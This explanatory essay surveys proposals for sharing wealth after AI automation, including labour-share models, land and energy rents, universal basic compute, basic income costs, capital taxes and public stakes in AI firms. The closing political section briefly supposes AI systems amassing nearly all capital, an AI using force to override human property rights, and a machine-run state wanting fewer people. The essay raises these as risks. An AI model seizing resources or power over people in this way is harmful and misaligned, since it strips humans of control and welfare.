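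Wages can also rise while labour's share of income falls, as in Restrepo's model. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that a declining labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. This result applies to economies in which labour still matters, so it is more reassuring about the next stage of automation than about the final stage.

Other critics, like Imas, expect people to keep earning money from work that customers want a human to do. The technology writer Ben Thompson makes this case in a reply that Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises. Trammell takes the idea seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines people whose satisfaction is

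10 × (1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods each person has and *L* the amount of human work, such as live music. Machine-made goods can give up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work. But people gradually tire of them, and the supply of human work stays limited. With *L* fixed at 1, labour receives 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when it is 5 and 99 per cent when it is 10.

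Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share of income to approach zero. Instead of paying for human work, people might spend their money on natural beaches, which would also stay scarce, or keep spending more on weapons and lawyers to beat their rivals. Attending a concert takes time that people could spend on better machine-made entertainment. Similarly, few people today would choose a slow, bumpy horse over a car, even if the horse were free. Most of the money for human work might also go to a few stars and do little for everyone else.

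### Owning land and owning energy

Song's model of chairs, plots and energy shows how different kinds of property combine. Once people have the chairs they want,

access share = (1 − *d*) × share of purchasing power + *d* × share of plots

Here the access share is the fraction of the plots and of the remaining energy that a person gets to use. Purchasing power is the energy a person owns minus the cost of their chairs, and *d* is the fraction of the remaining spending that goes to plots.

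Suppose two families own 100 units of energy and 10 plots of land between them, chairs cost nothing, and *d* is one half. People then spend as much on plots as on energy, so each plot costs 10 units of energy. The Smiths own 80 units of energy and two plots, worth 100 units in all. The Joneses own 20 units and eight plots, also worth 100. After trading, each family uses half of everything. The table shows what happens if the government then divides the land equally.

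| Who owns what at the start | Smiths' access share | After an equal division of land |
|---|---|---|
| Smiths have 80% of energy and 20% of plots | 50% | 65% |
| Smiths have 80% of energy and 80% of plots | 80% | 65% |

In the first case, land reform makes the families less equal, because the Joneses' land had made up for their lack of energy. Some pensioners are in a similar position, with a valuable house but a small income. The second case is probably more typical, since rich people tend to own more of everything. A family with neither land nor energy has an access share of zero, no matter how cheap chairs become.

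### How long computing power would pay

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone would be enough. According to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), he now favours giving people either a share of computing power, which he calls "universal basic compute", or a stake in AI wealth through public funds. The value of a share of computing power would depend on how long it could earn a scarcity rent, which is income from owning something whose supply cannot be increased.

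In one of two cases that Song compares, producers combine a fixed stock of computers with energy to meet a fixed demand, and the computers' earnings stay in proportion to spending on energy. If both start at 100 units and better technology cuts energy spending to 1, the computers' earnings also fall to 1. In Song's simulation, these earnings fall almost to zero even though the number of computers stays the same.

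In the other case, the computers can finish only a limited number of jobs, however much the rest of the technology improves. When people want more jobs done than the computers can handle, they have to outbid each other, and the computers' owners collect the money as rent. In this simulation, the rent rises from 446 to 607 units.

Owners of computing power can earn rent today because demand exceeds supply. But self-replicating machines could build more computers until energy or the capacity to shed heat became the limit. The rent would then go to whoever owned the energy or the right to release heat. If a scheme to share ownership gave families only chips, the chips might also be obsolete within a few years, so a lasting scheme would have to replace them or give people a claim on whatever was scarce at the time.

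### Comparing the remedies

Most proposals either give people money or give them something that earns money.

| Remedy | What people receive | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Basic or "high" income | Regular cash payments | High taxes, and a later government can stop the payments |
| Public fund | Dividends from shares the state holds | The income depends on profits, and the state profits from firms it regulates |
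| Personal shareholdings | Property of their own | People who lose it may have no wages with which to rebuild it |
| Taxes on land and other rents | Cash or public services | Revenue cannot exceed the rent |
| Free basics | Food, housing or care | Officials decide what people get |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests paying for it with taxes on AI companies or a higher tax on capital gains. Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reports that he also wants tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs, and insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has been cautious about basic income but now says it deserves serious consideration.

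Paying roughly 350 million Americans $1,000 a month each would cost about $4.2 trillion a year, or 13 per cent of American output of about $33 trillion. If Musk's "universal high income" meant $100,000 a person each year, it would be impossible at present, because the payments would exceed the country's entire output. If output rose tenfold at constant prices, the smaller payment would take 1.3 per cent of it and the larger about 11 per cent.

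It is hard to tax owners who can invest elsewhere. Trammell and Patel want a global tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, and heavy taxes on large inheritances. Suppose two countries have equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, so investors put all their new money into the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. At 100 per cent, it would take about seven months.

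Albrecht adds that people could still respond to a global tax by saving less. If savers require a 5 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax on returns means that a machine has to earn 10 per cent. Firms would then use fewer machines, and workers with less equipment would earn lower wages. That loss is serious while most people live on wages. It matters much less once wages are negligible, because the tax revenue could be worth more to people than the wages they lose. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the tax would still slow growth. They note that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving, but it would not stop wealth from becoming concentrated either.

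### A public stake in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders proposes that the public own part of AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund, under a bill his office announced on 18 June 2026 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would give the fund half of their stock, according to Fortune (2026). Newsday reported that a seven-person commission would use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions.

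Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to earn a 5 per cent dividend, or $350 billion a year. That would pay each American about $1,000 a year, a twelfth of the basic income in the earlier calculation. A fund with the same return would need $84 trillion to pay $1,000 a month.

Even $1,000 may be optimistic. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that the companies are struggling to become profitable, and unprofitable companies can rarely afford dividends. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that they differ greatly from the industries that usually pay for national funds, such as Norway's oil industry. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that the government would control the companies and also have a reason never to let them fail. The government would also gain from high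 prices, so citizens might lose more as customers than they received in dividends. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in a diversified mix of AI companies and other long-term investments, according to The Decoder. The company also warned that the gains might go mainly to a few firms like itself. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* supports broader ownership because wealth will increasingly go to those who "own the robots".

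Giving people their own shares would leave less power with the state. Trammell and Patel suggest grants at birth and rules that let small investors pool their money to earn the same returns as large ones. But people who sold their shares and spent the money might never recover, and their children might not either. Trammell and Patel therefore think the law might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital.

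### Land taxes and free basics

A landlord cannot escape a land tax by moving a field abroad, and the tax does not reduce the amount of land. But it can raise no more than the land earns in rent. If a field earns $100 a year, nobody will want to own it once the annual tax exceeds $100. Trammell and Patel conclude that natural resources could supply at most about 5 per cent of income for now, which is too little to contain inequality. Including urban land would raise the figure, as would growth that made land and energy scarcer.

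Even at five per cent of output, land rent might be enough to prevent poverty. Five per cent of American output is about $1.65 trillion, or $4,700 a person. If output rose tenfold and rent's share stayed the same, rent would come to $47,000 a person. To raise that much, the government would have to take all of the rent and separate the value of land from the value of the buildings and irrigation on it.

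Governments could also provide basic goods free. Song shows that people usually prefer cash that costs the government the same amount, because they can spend it on the same goods or on something else. But free goods are the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum. If the aim is for every child to have ten meals a week, the government can supply the meals. With cash, it would have to pay enough that even families with other priorities chose to buy all ten.

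Scarce goods such as sea views need a different method. The government could give everyone equal points that they cannot sell. This would give equal access to people with equal tastes, but someone who cared little for the sea could not trade a view for more energy.

### Common ownership and the market

In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British journalist Aaron Bastani argues that automation and cheap solar energy could bring abundance, but that private companies will keep goods artificially scarce so they can charge for them. His proposals include free public services, such as housing, transport and health care, and more businesses owned in common.

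Market liberals reply, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945, that prices contain information no planner has. When the price of copper rises, thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know that a mine has flooded. Competition also lets a firm try an idea that officials would have rejected. In the debate over Trammell and Patel's essay, the investor Garry Tan argued that open markets would do more for people than redistribution.

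The argument about information is weaker if AI runs the firms. Trammell and Patel describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital but AI entrepreneurs compete, follow prices and introduce new products. Citizens would receive cash and decide what to buy. This would preserve much of what Hayek valued in markets, but whoever controlled the state would also control everyone's income. Private ownership could leave some people with neither wages nor capital, and the blogger Zvi, replying to Tan in *Dos Capital*, argues that falling prices cannot save them.

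### How little redistribution might be enough

Zvi thinks a very small tax could let everyone live in great comfort if the economy became rich enough. He cares more about how much people have than about the gap between them, and would happily let others own galaxies if he had 1,000 times his present wealth and did not age.

Freitas estimates that a household nanofactory could make the 1,100 kilograms of goods each person might use in a year for $1,100, or $1 a kilogram. Supplying that much to every American would take about 1.2 per cent of today's output. Wealthy people could pay for much of this through charity, even if they were not especially generous.

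The calculation leaves out land, energy for other uses, and any services that still need people. It also holds only if sellers of designs charge close to cost. Even a small bill might go unpaid. Many people in poorer countries go hungry, although food is cheap by the standards of rich countries. Countries without valuable AI companies would have much less to tax, and Trammell and Patel consider large transfers between countries even less likely than transfers within them.

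### Whether politics would permit it

In *Trekonomics*, Manu Saadia argues that post-scarcity depends less on material wealth than on how a society chooses to organise itself. In *Star Trek*, the Federation treats the replicator as a public good, while the Ferengi, a species of traders, charge people to use the same machine. But a society must also produce enough, since today's output would not make everyone rich even if people shared it equally.

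Vinod Khosla drew a similar distinction when he replied to Musk that money would stop mattering "only if the politics permits". According to Lichtenberg, Khosla sees the technology of abundance and the political will to share it as separate problems.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that an elite with capable AI and humanoid robots would have no incentive to support a basic income, because it would no longer depend on the rest of the population. Until now, owners have needed workers and states have needed soldiers. He also argues that industrial countries built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolution. An elite free of these pressures might even reverse older reforms such as public education. Carvalho considers this catastrophe unlikely. He sees competition policy as a critical safeguard, but it would not be enough by itself, because competing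 owners could all stop needing workers.

People also share for reasons other than self-interest. Rich countries pay pensions to people whose labour nobody needs, because pensioners vote and other people care about them. Trammell and Patel think redistribution would become easier while democracy lasted, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters regard inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also suggest that people could keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, for example with engineered viruses. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and Zvi both think such threats would not work. A virus kills people, not machines, so the threat could give a state run by machines a reason to want fewer people.

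Zvi also doubts that property would protect anyone. If AI systems could own capital, they might invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it. Even if they could not own capital, a ruler or an AI with enough force could ignore human property rights. Shares are probably harder to take away than a yearly payment, but both depend on a government that enforces the rules.

Donald Trump and Sanders have both shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Zuckerman suggests that the companies may welcome a government stake as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. But in NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*, Sanders said that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about his plan for companies to give up half of their stock, and that none of the other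 major chief executives supported it. If Carvalho is right about where political power comes from, the public has a better chance of overcoming that resistance now, while companies still need workers, than after full automation.
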